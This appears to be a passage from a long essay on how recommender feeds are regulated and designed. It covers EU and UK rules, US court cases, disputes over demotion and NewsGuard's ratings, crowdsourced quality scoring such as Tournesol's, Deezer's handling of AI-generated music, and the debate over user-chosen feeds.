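A recommender that broke up every run of videos about eating disorders would also break up supportive online communities, unless it could tell videos about recovery from videos that encourage the disorders. The chief executive of Beat, a British eating disorder charity, told the BBC that such communities can make people feel less isolated while they struggle to get treatment.

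### Addictive design

Other European cases concern how an app holds people's attention, whatever they are watching. In February 2026 the European Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission is concerned that constant new videos put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). It suggested that TikTok switch off infinite scroll, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender (Verfassungsblog, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

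In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). In December it applied the two articles to scam advertisements, a harm that has little to do with ranking, and preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

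A rule about design has a large advantage over a rule about content, because officials don't need to decide which videos are bad. But they can't tell addiction from enjoyment by watch time. A break that people can dismiss is a light burden on someone happily watching cookery videos. A ban on personalised recommendations would be a much heavier burden and would need stronger evidence.

In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) doubts that fines alone will change much, since Meta takes in about $650 million a day. He wants regulators to set measurable targets for each safeguard and appoint independent monitors to check whether the company meets them.

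### Lists of harms in Britain and China

British law is more specific than the Digital Services Act about which content is harmful, but its main duties on legal content protect only children. In the Online Safety Act, the worst categories are pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A second group includes bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. Since July 2025, the regulator, Ofcom, has told risky services through its codes to keep content likely to be in the first group out of children's feeds, and to make the second group much less prominent.

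Companies must also assess how their algorithms could harm children, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Parliament chose the categories, so voters can hold MPs responsible for them, but companies still use classifiers to decide whether a particular video encourages an eating disorder or describes recovering from one. In June 2026 the government announced a plan to keep under-16s off the major platforms from spring 2027, a blunter measure that doesn't depend on classifying individual videos.

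China's rules go well beyond preventing harm. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", the Communist Party's phrase for uplifting content that supports its aims. Companies must show approved material in prominent places such as home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

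Many Western critics of recommenders would welcome parts of the same regulations. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, restrict price discrimination, protect delivery workers from algorithms that set their schedules, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. But the body that protects users from addiction also decides which political views are healthy. This arrangement fits Milano and colleagues' warning that a government could use an ethical filter to hide politically sensitive material.

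European law could drift in that direction too, since "civic discourse" and "well-being" are broad terms, but the EU has more protection against it. Platforms can challenge the Commission in independent courts, journalists can criticize its decisions, and the Act doesn't require any platform to promote an official view. These protections don't guarantee that the Commission will define harm well, but they make a bad definition easier to overturn.

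### When is a ranking protected speech?

American governments have less power to define harm, because the First Amendment protects most lawful speech. It may also protect a platform's ranking of content, depending partly on how the platform produces the ranking.

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely because conservatives believed the companies were suppressing their views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. But a majority said that when a platform such as Facebook or YouTube applies its own standards to decide what appears in its main feed, it makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does. The government can't override those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

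The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards set by the platform. A feed that only maximises watch time may therefore not be protected speech, while YouTube's decision to demote flat-earth videos appears to be. This gives companies that want constitutional protection a reason to say that their ranking expresses values, although companies have often defended engagement ranking by saying that it doesn't.

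Claiming a ranking as speech can also expose a platform to liability. Later in 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge to her. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so the protection didn't cover it. Another appeals court disagreed in 2025, holding that the same protection blocked a claim over Facebook's algorithm.

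California has tried to regulate design instead. Its law SB 976 forbids "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents, according to a summary by IHPL (2026), a health policy institute at Loma Linda University. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to impose a blanket block on the feed rules, partly because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on its details. Private lawsuits have also targeted design. In March 2026, Meta and YouTube lost a landmark trial over social media addiction, according to Citinewsroom.

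### Is demotion censorship?

Supporters of demotion see it as the mildest useful response to harmful content. Platformer quotes the technologist Aza Raskin's distinction between freedom of expression and "freedom of reach". On this view, a man who thinks the earth is flat may say so on YouTube but has no right to have YouTube recommend him to strangers. Every feed has a limited number of places, so ranking one video higher always means ranking another lower. Demoting a doubtful video also does less damage than deleting it when the classifier is wrong.

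Critics reply that people usually can't see when their posts have been demoted. Lucas Holtvluwer made this argument in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, published in a Canadian conservative outlet soon after YouTube's 2019 announcement. He warned that without clear standards YouTube would slowly edge out voices at the margins. The complaint also comes from outside conservative circles. Mozilla Foundation's *Building a more responsible recommending ecosystem* describes demotion as an opaque grey area and cites evidence that platforms wrongly remove more posts by marginalised people, such as Black users discussing racial justice. Users' reports suggest that demotion follows a similar pattern, though people can easily be wrong about why a post did badly.

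Demotion can also be severe. In Narayanan's simulation, cutting each user's chance of seeing a post by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. A creator who loses nine-tenths of her audience loses almost as much as she would if the platform deleted her video, but without the notice that comes with a deletion.

"Censorship" is too strong a word for most demotion by private companies, since the post remains available and the author can publish elsewhere. The word fits better when a government demands the demotion, openly or privately. But the critics are right that secrecy makes demotion worse. When a classifier penalises a post for its subject, the post has been judged in a way that it hasn't when it ranks low because few people wanted it, and the author has some claim to know what the judgement was.

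### Notice, evidence and appeal

Mozilla recommends that a platform tell users when it demotes their posts, which ones and why. European law already requires something close to this. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons when they restrict the visibility of a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms, and later articles give users a free complaints process and access to independent dispute bodies. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the Act by making Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account harder to find without properly explaining why.

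Borderline content is hard to fit into this scheme. A video that comes close to breaking YouTube's rules hasn't broken them, so the platform could argue that it doesn't owe the creator an explanation. Creators whose posts are both legal and permitted might then have the least right to an explanation, even though they have the strongest grounds for complaint. Legislators could close this gap by requiring platforms to give notice whenever they penalise a post for its content, however they categorise it.

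Warning users about their posts helps spammers, who can adjust the posts until the warnings stop. Platforms could reasonably withhold details from accounts that post the same advertisement 500 times a day, but they have less excuse for withholding them from someone who has posted one video about vaccines.

Mozilla wants platforms to publish how much content they demote, how much of it they later remove and how often people still see it. These totals would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether the demotions were correct. To check that, independent researchers would need to judge random samples of both demoted and undemoted posts. The undemoted sample would have to be large. If 1% of videos are borderline and the classifier catches 80% of them, only about two in every 1,000 videos it passes will be borderline.

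An appeal does little good if it goes back to the same classifier. A person should review the decision and be able to restore the post's reach while people still care about the subject. For a politician's campaign post, that means before the election. Platforms could not offer a full hearing for every demoted post, but they could start with cases in which the author loses a large audience or income.

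This procedure works for penalties on particular posts but less well for limits on repetition, where TikTok might hold back a harmless video about sadness only because one viewer has already seen 40 others. The creator has done nothing wrong and may have lost only that one view. The viewer has more reason to be told, and TikTok could let them watch the video anyway, although for a 13-year-old that might defeat the purpose of the limit.

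## Who decides which content is high quality?

Demoting harmful posts settles only a small part of a ranking. Suppose a news app has 1,000 articles and can show a reader ten. If it rejects 20 as harmful, it still has to choose ten from the other 980. For that it needs a way to judge which articles are better, which a definition of harm doesn't provide.

A platform can treat harm as a yes-or-no question, but quality comes in degrees. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) point out that some videos are very bad to recommend, others are fairly good, and a few are important enough to show to huge numbers of people. When a platform wrongly demotes a video, its creator has a decision to contest, if she finds out about it. But a good video that the platform fails to promote is hard to tell apart from thousands of others that few people wanted to watch.

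Someone has to judge which content is high quality. Even the Add News ranking depended on a decision about which outlets were credible. Platforms and researchers have tried giving this job to experts and paid evaluators, the general public, and volunteers who vote on what others should see.

### YouTube's authoritative sources

YouTube at first put its most popular videos on one big "trending" page. Few people watched them, according to Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021). YouTube now personalises its recommendations, but since 2017 it has also given priority to "authoritative" sources on subjects such as news and science. Its evaluators consider the expertise and reputation of the speaker or channel, the video's main topic and whether the video delivers what it promises. In 2019 YouTube said that high-authority channels supplied 93% of the top ten results for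 searches about news events.

That figure shows that YouTube was applying its policy, but not that viewers were better informed, because YouTube also decided which channels had high authority.

Recommendations may follow a different pattern from search results. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's News section during the 2022 French presidential campaign. After a video by a politician or a YouTube creator, the next recommendation was usually another of the same kind. YouTube under-recommended newspapers, television and especially radio after these videos. The researchers conclude that the system steers viewers towards sources that suit its engagement ranking. The study measures the decline of traditional outlets, not of accuracy, because a politician's own speech isn't necessarily worse than a television panel discussing it. But those outlets have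 the established reputations that YouTube says it rewards.

### Raters with a minute per video

Paid evaluators who faithfully apply a bad definition of quality can produce strange results. *YouTube Has A Massive Child Exploitation Problem*, a BuzzFeed News article from December 2017, described 64 pages of guidelines for contractors whose ratings helped train YouTube's search system. The guidelines defined quality as "how much effort or skill was required" to make a video, and raters were to look for signs such as editing and sound mixing.

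One example was a video that set a moaning noise to jarring music and disturbing images. YouTube told raters to give it the highest possible rating because its author seemed to have made the animation and soundtrack himself. YouTube also counted him as an authority because he had a channel of similar videos and an online shop.

Rewarding effort could favor many of the disturbing videos then aimed at children, because they were also carefully edited. One rater told BuzzFeed News that they could flag a violent video but still had to call it high quality if the task asked about quality. The examples for judging whether a video suited children were also confusing, ruling out Taylor Swift's "Bad Blood" as too violent but allowing "moderate animal violence". The rater who supplied them had stopped trying to learn them and instead asked whether they would want their own child to watch.

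Better guidelines wouldn't have relieved the time pressure on raters. One rater said that one minute per video was a generous estimate, though some videos lasted hours, and the contracting company could penalise people who worked slowly. Another, after a warning about speed, admitted to rating videos without watching them.

YouTube replied that these raters only sampled the quality of search results and did not determine where a video ranked. Bart Selman, a professor of artificial intelligence at Cornell, thought they still had considerable influence, because their ratings affect the order of results and most people look only at the first few. BuzzFeed interviewed ten raters, too few to show how common careless ratings were. The guidelines YouTube described in 2019 were at least public, so outsiders could look for similar examples in them.

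### NewsGuard and the argument over its ratings

Evaluators can save a lot of time by rating news outlets instead of individual articles. NewsGuard, which Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate thousands of outlets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a subscription costs $4.95 a month, but that much of the company's business comes from firms that advise advertisers on where to place ads.

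NewsGuard rates news sites on nine published criteria, most of which concern procedure, such as whether a site corrects its errors and says who owns it. A site earns 22 of the 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false or seriously misleading content, so one that failed only that test would still score 78. Each site also gets a single rating, so its best investigation and its worst column receive the same score.

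Because advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings, a low score can cost a site money. Sites across the political spectrum have objected to their scores, and some conservative ones have asked the government to act, according to FIRE, the free-speech group that represents NewsGuard in court. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection regulator, began investigating whether the advertising industry had conspired to deprive "disfavored" media of revenue. NewsGuard had to hand over more than 40,000 pages of documents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute*.

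The FTC also allowed two advertising giants, Omnicom and IPG, to merge on condition that the new company didn't use certain ratings of news outlets. NewsGuard's complaint (2026) quotes the order as covering ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions. The FTC had already denied retaliating. It dropped the investigation in April, after three other advertising groups agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or similar ratings, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A judge then refused to temporarily block the FTC because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed, and the appeal was heard in October.

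The FTC's concern about collusion has some merit. An outlet can survive one agency's low opinion, but it may not survive if every large agency buys advertising from the same list. The merger condition is harder to defend, because it stops a company from using a judgement about accuracy even when nobody is colluding. In a petition against the investigation, NewsGuard (2026) argued that governments, secret algorithms and partisan groups should not decide what news people consume. Publishers can at least check NewsGuard's criteria, and advertisers can ignore its scores.

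A gap between the average scores of left-wing and right-wing sites wouldn't prove that the ratings are biased, since the sites may differ in how often they publish falsehoods. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they mostly agreed. This agreement makes it less likely that the ratings are arbitrary, but people in the same profession may share a bias.

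### Can the public recognise reliable news?

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg proposed that Facebook let its users judge news sources. Facebook would ask them whether they knew a source and, if so, whether they trusted it. It would then show more news from widely trusted sources.

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, tested whether ordinary people's trust in a news source is a good guide to its quality. In two surveys, 1,010 and 970 Americans rated 60 sources: mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites and websites that published blatant falsehoods. Democrats and Republicans both trusted the mainstream outlets most, although the difference was smaller among Republicans. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, every mainstream source but one scored higher than every partisan or false one.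 The public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The choice of sources made a correlation as high as 0.90 easier to achieve. If the sources fall into clearly different groups, people can match the fact-checkers well by telling a national newspaper from a hoax site, even if they can't tell a good newspaper from a mediocre one. A recommender has to choose between good and mediocre sources far more often than between newspapers and hoax sites.

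People also tended to distrust sources they had never heard of. This protects them from new hoax sites, but it penalises a careful new local paper just as much. Facebook's plan to count only people who knew a source would have removed this bias, but Pennycook and Rand found that it made the ratings much less effective, probably because the people who have heard of a hoax site include many of its fans.

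Users might also answer dishonestly if they knew that their answers affected the ranking. In *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) told half of 984 Americans that their answers would affect it. That half's answers were more divided by party than the other half's, but they separated reliable sites from unreliable ones equally well. This is only modest reassurance, because someone who owns a hoax site has a much stronger motive to cheat than a survey respondent does.

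Tests of how well the public judges individual articles have given mixed results. Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to judge the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group agreed with three fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Godel and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, collected judgements of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. In their study, the public did not match the professionals, and the best results came from people who knew a lot about politics. New stories may be harder to judge because nobody has had time to debunk them, but platforms have to decide whether to promote stories while they are still new.

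### Tournesol

Volunteers on Tournesol judge which YouTube videos deserve a large audience. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, built Tournesol with friends in their spare time and in 2021 set up a non-profit association to run it. One of the founders, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, makes science videos for YouTube.

A contributor chooses two videos they have watched and moves a slider towards the one that "should be largely recommended". They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as which is more reliable, important, clear or entertaining, or better for diversity and inclusion. Contributors cannot see one another's votes, which should keep earlier votes from influencing later ones. VentureBeat describes research in which one extra upvote on a comment led others to upvote it too.

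Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons over star ratings because people use stars differently. If only strict reviewers rate a mathematics video, it may get a lower score for reliability than a sloppy video with lenient reviewers. In a comparison, the same person judges both videos.

Combining the criteria is harder. A fairly reliable video is much better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video may be only slightly better still, so adding up points would give too much weight to the second difference. The founders also expected most contributors to go by each criterion's name without reading its definition.

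Tournesol turns the votes into a public score in four steps:

1. It gives each contributor voting rights.
2. It converts each person's comparisons into scores for the videos they compared.
3. It adjusts these scores so that different people's scores are on the same scale.
4. It combines them in a way that limits the influence of fake or extreme votes.

Voting rights depend on trust. Contributors earn trust either by having an email address from a domain where an attacker would struggle to create many accounts, such as a university's, or by getting trusted contributors to vouch for them.

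### From comparisons to scores

The second step builds on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. If videos A and B have scores θ_A and θ_B, the model says:

chance that A beats B = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

Tournesol first used a version of this model, but it was designed for wins and losses. A contributor who left the slider in the middle, meaning that the two videos were equally good, had no effect on the scores. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extended the model to sliders. The slider has 21 positions, which the model converts to a number *r* between −1 and 1. The number is positive if the contributor prefers the first video. The contributor's scores are the ones that minimise:

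Σ θ² / (2σ²) + Σ [log(sinh *d* / *d*) − *r* × *d*]

The first sum covers the videos and pulls every score towards 0, more strongly if σ² is small. The second covers the comparisons and favours scores that fit the slider settings. In each comparison, *d* is the first video's score minus the second's. Under the model, the average slider setting for a given *d* is coth *d* − 1/*d*. Here sinh and coth are standard hyperbolic functions.

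Suppose Maya prefers a vaccine explainer to a chess lesson, and the chess lesson to a prank video. Both times she moves the slider halfway to the end, so *r* = 0.5. If σ² = 1, the explainer scores 0.38, the chess lesson 0 and the prank −0.38. She never compared the explainer with the prank, but the model can still calculate how far apart they are.

The explainer's score, 0.376 before rounding, shows how the two sums balance. For a gap of that size, the model predicts a slider setting of only 0.124. The pull towards 0 accounts for the other 0.376 of the 0.5 that Maya gave. This pull is useful when a score depends on one comparison, since she may have misclicked.

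Fageot and colleagues proved that a video's score always rises when it does better in a comparison, and that a single comparison can change a person's scores only by a limited amount. This limit is loose. With σ² = 1, it is about 5.7 for all the scores together, many times larger than Maya's scores. They also tested the model on simulated data, where finer sliders gave more accurate scores, but Tournesol chose 21 slider positions to avoid giving people too many choices.

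### Putting the votes together

Each person's scores always average 0, so they can't be compared directly with another person's. If Priya compares only the vaccine explainer and an even better lecture, and moves the slider halfway towards the lecture, the lecture scores 0.30 and the explainer −0.30. The explainer's score is negative only because Priya compared it with something excellent, but it is nearly as low as the score Maya gave the prank.

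Tournesol corrects this by shifting and stretching people's scores until they agree as closely as possible on the videos they have in common. Adding 0.68 to both of Priya's scores gives the explainer 0.38, the same as Maya's score, and the lecture 0.98. Stretching corrects for people who move the slider only slightly. The method works only if contributors choose some of the same videos, and in 2021 Hoang and colleagues found that many videos had few links to the rest.

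The last step combines the adjusted scores. Suppose four trusted contributors give the prank video −0.4, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. Its maker then creates ten fake accounts, which all score it 3. Tournesol doesn't trust these accounts, so in this example each gets a tenth of a vote.

| Method | Prank video's score |
|---|---|
| Average, one vote per account | 2.05 |
| Median, one vote per account | 3 |
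| Average, with reduced votes for the fake accounts | 0.34 |
| Median, with reduced votes for the fake accounts | −0.3 |

Only the last method keeps the score close to what the real contributors thought. Tournesol's published method uses a median of this kind, with an extra term that pulls a video's score towards 0 when few people have voted on it. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that no formula can protect the scores if attackers control most of the votes.

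A median follows the majority even when everybody is honest. Community Notes requires approval from volunteers who usually disagree. Tournesol has no such requirement, so if most of its contributors share a political outlook, their taste will determine the scores.

### Can volunteers speak for the public?

Tournesol is still small. Its Firefox extension had 1,707 users in May 2026, and Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* listed more than 4,000 users of the Chrome version in February. Many of these users may watch the recommended videos without comparing any.

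Posts in the forum *Tournesol (English)* give a ranking of about 11,500 videos in English, with 15 to 19 new ones in some weeks, while YouTube chooses from billions. Between 4 and 47 contributors had rated each video featured in the posts. One video reached the top 3% based on 18 comparisons by four people.

In 2021 a few people supplied most of the ratings. Hoang and colleagues expected tech-savvy young men to be over-represented, as they are in many online projects, but had not measured this. The voting rules could add another imbalance. The founders' list of trusted email domains included EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, but not Gmail, and they admitted that this excluded most potential contributors. Vouching lets more people in, but people mostly vouch for people they know, so a doctor in Geneva will probably get full voting rights more easily than a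 bus driver in Marseille.

Tournesol's founders have considered giving extra votes to members of under-represented groups. If 5 of 100 contributors were over 65, and people of that age made up a fifth of the public, each of the five would need 4.75 votes. Those five would represent everyone over 65, although pensioners who compare YouTube videos as a hobby may not be typical. Tournesol would also have to check people's ages, because anyone could lie about their age to get more votes. Another idea is to give experts more votes on subjects such as vaccines, but somebody would have to decide who the experts are.

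Tournesol's contributors have usually watched the videos they rate, unlike some of YouTube's paid raters. Their scores are reasonable evidence of what they recommend, but can't show what the public would recommend. To learn that, Tournesol would need a random sample of people willing to watch videos they hadn't chosen, and it would probably have to pay them. Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that the project's main limitation was "the lack of data".

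### Does it matter how something was made?

The music service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, a rule that doesn't require anyone to judge a song. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, from October 2026, Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer (2026) said in June that the tracks stay on the service for anyone who wants to listen to them.

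The rule's main attraction is that software can apply it. If the average track lasts three minutes, 90,000 tracks take 4,500 hours to play, and Deezer would need more than 560 people working eight-hour days to hear each one once. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Its head of research has called much of this music spam, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025).

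Fraudulent streams are evidence about the uploaders, though, not about how the tracks sound. Deezer already excludes those streams from royalty calculations, and it could do that without penalising people who upload AI-generated music honestly. Michigan Public reports that Deezer's detector recognises the output of only some music generators and that people can get around it. A determined fraudster is therefore more likely to escape the rule than a hobbyist.

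Deezer's own survey casts doubt on origin as a measure of quality. In October 2025, Deezer commissioned a poll of 9,000 adults in eight countries (Deezer, 2025). The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* reports that 97% could not tell AI-generated music from music made by people, but 80% wanted clear labels. Many listeners evidently care where a song came from even if they can't hear the difference. Their answers support labelling AI-generated music, but don't show that people would object to hearing a good AI-generated song in their recommendations.

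It's also hard to say which tracks should count as fully AI-generated. A singer who uses AI for one instrument hasn't made a fully AI-generated track. But someone who has lost the use of her hands might write the words, reject 50 versions of the tune and still have her song counted as fully AI-generated. In *Deezer’s New Model Involves Deleting “Non-Artist” Content, But Where is the Line?*, Dietrich raised the same difficulty about an earlier Deezer policy.

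Deezer's rule makes more sense as a way to treat musicians fairly. A recommendation is worth money, and a person with a music generator can submit thousands of songs to compete for it while a band is still recording one. Deezer can reasonably reserve its recommendations for people who put in that work. But the rule is a poor test of quality, because it excludes even an excellent AI-generated song while a dull one by a human band remains eligible.

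## Should people choose their own feed, or switch recommendation off?

Some critics argue that a dominant company funded by advertising cannot rank content ethically for billions of people, whatever its stated values, because nobody gave it the right to. They would object even if its ranking treated musicians fairly and promoted only excellent journalism. They want people to be able to turn the ranking off, use someone else's, or tell software in their own words what they want to see.

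### Power over attention

The philosopher Seth Lazar has developed this argument most fully. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that platforms govern public communication, partly by distributing attention. Attention is scarce, so a platform that gives more of it to one speaker leaves less for the others. A tenant loses out if their post about a dangerous boiler reaches nobody, even if every reader enjoyed the posts they saw instead.

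In related work, Lazar argues that power of this kind must be used for good aims, through proper procedures, and by people with the authority to use it. A list of values mainly addresses the aims. If Facebook adopted bridging-based ranking and it worked perfectly, the same executives could still drop it later, as Meta dropped its penalties for misinformation in 2025. Users would have no say in whether it was adopted or dropped.

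Advertising adds a conflict of interest, because the company sells the attention it directs and has a reason to record everything people do. But this is the weaker half of the criticism, because a subscription service with no serious rivals would have the same unaccountable power, and a company with no advertisers can still mistake compulsive use for enjoyment.

People can be said to agree to a small forum's ranking by using it. This doesn't hold for Facebook, because someone who leaves may lose touch with everyone who stays, and people who never joined still live with its effects on elections. But a company's lack of authority doesn't make all its rankings equally bad. It does the right thing if it stops recommending dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder, even without a mandate. Lazar's argument supports limiting and sharing the power to rank, but he doesn't conclude that ranking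 should end.

### The platforms' case for ranking

Ranking helps people find things they value but would never have searched for, and it gives unknown creators an audience. Without ranking, a new user who follows nobody would see an empty page. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer an unranked feed but engage less when they get one.

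Lower engagement is poor evidence that people are worse off, since they may have left because they had seen what they came for. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement feed across all tweets, though not for political ones. That finding is better evidence for the companies' position.

Another defence confuses ranking with moderation. In *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), one company told Channel 4 News that its automated system removes more than 90% of hate speech, self-harm material and graphic violence before any user sees or reports it. The system could still do this for people who switch recommendations off.

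### The right to refuse in Europe

The Digital Services Act already gives Europeans a limited right to refuse personalised recommendations. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) summarises the two main provisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any ways to influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must also give people a directly accessible setting where they can choose one and change their choice. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour).

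Article 38 doesn't require a chronological feed. When TikTok announced its non-personalised feed in 2023, it said people who turned personalisation off would see videos popular locally and around the world. Such a feed doesn't use a profile of the viewer, but it still relies on other people's engagement.

The right is also of little use if the app doesn't save the choice. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds that weren't based on profiling, but returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice. Meta said it would appeal.

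### Australia's law

In September 2026, the Australian government announced a policy to make the choice more prominent. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask what they want as their default feed. People over 16 will be able to opt in to personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. The government has promised to use the Digital Duty of Care Act to carry out the policy. Parliament passed the Act on 25 November 2026, and it requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm.

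No platform has to send that notice yet. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the September draft, explains that the draft let the communications minister order services to provide "user empowerment tools". The feed choice would be one of these tools, but it wasn't written into the draft itself. After the vote, GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) confirmed that the minister still has to make the rules. The broader duty takes effect after a 12-month transition.

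The rules will also have to specify how platforms order posts. In *Social media laws*, Rintoul described the alternative feed as chronological, but the government's statement specifies only whose posts the feed will contain. A platform might be able to rank friends' posts by predicted engagement and still comply. Mallesons also found it unclear whether a platform could satisfy the minister by letting people adjust their recommendations instead of letting them turn recommendations off.

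Teach Us Consent, a group founded by Chanel Contos, started the campaign. In December 2025 it published an open letter asking for recommendations to be off unless people turned them on, and more than 15,000 Australians supported it, Channel 4 News reported. The Greens put the same demand into a bill in April, according to their *Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails* (2026). The government chose a prompt instead of an "off" default. Teach Us Consent considers this consistent with its aims and is now campaigning in Britain.

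Labor needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, where the bill passed 36 to 23. In return, it raised the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It also gave users a right to sue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

The conservative opposition voted against the bill. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The American ambassador said that vague definitions of harm and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. These are serious objections to the wider duty, but they hardly apply to the feed choice, which doesn't require a platform to remove anything. The opposition's complaint about the minister's powers is more relevant,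 since one politician will decide what form the choice takes. Rintoul notes that the Senate can strike down the minister's rules.

### What happens when people switch ranking off

The largest test took place during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues described it in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, and Meta gave a random group on each platform a chronological feed for three months.

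These people spent much less time on the platforms, and some of those on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both Facebook and Instagram, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge.

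Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had changed the ordinary feed during the experiment. Around the election it took emergency measures that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranking that showed less of this news than usual. Their objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, which might have been different in a normal month.

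The experiment also can't show what would happen if everyone switched. Most of the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, and publishers were still writing for those feeds. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that people take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, so the experiment may have ended just as its participants finished adjusting.

Switching recommendation off can also come too late to undo its influence on whom people follow. In Gauthier and colleagues' later study of X, people who switched the algorithm off kept following activists it had introduced to them. An Australian who chooses a following-only feed after ten years on X will get posts from a list of accounts shaped partly by X's recommender, much more so than if she had made that choice on the day she joined.

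Neither experiment tested whether letting people choose their feed protects them from addiction or harmful videos. The Rundown's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* concludes that nobody has yet shown that it does, and that the best immediate justification for the policy is that it gives people more control.

### Ranking by somebody else

Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel proposed a way to keep ranking without leaving it to the platform. In their 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay *How to Save Democracy From Technology*, they compared a platform's power over public debate to a loaded weapon lying on a table. They argued that a democracy shouldn't depend on the good intentions of the people in the room, even if none of them plans to use it. They doubted that breaking up Facebook would help for long, because people want to be where their friends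 are and one of the new companies would probably grow to dominate again.

Their remedy was middleware, independent software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. A user might choose a service run by a newspaper, a church or a university. The platform would pass posts to that service, which would label, remove or reorder them, and the user would see the result inside the usual app. Facebook would keep its network of friends but lose much of its control over what users see. Governments would probably have to force platforms to cooperate.

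Daphne Keller, a lawyer who supports the idea, set out its practical problems in *Making Middleware Work*, also from 2021. Processing a huge platform's posts quickly is technically difficult. The services need income, and if they sell advertisements they may pursue engagement too. Each service would also have to pay people to judge content in many languages, duplicating the work of the others.

Privacy may be the hardest of her problems. If Ana lets a middleware company rank her Facebook feed, the company has to read what Ben posted for his friends, and Ben never agreed to that. Leaving out private posts would protect Ben, but then the company couldn't rank the posts from friends that many people joined Facebook to see.

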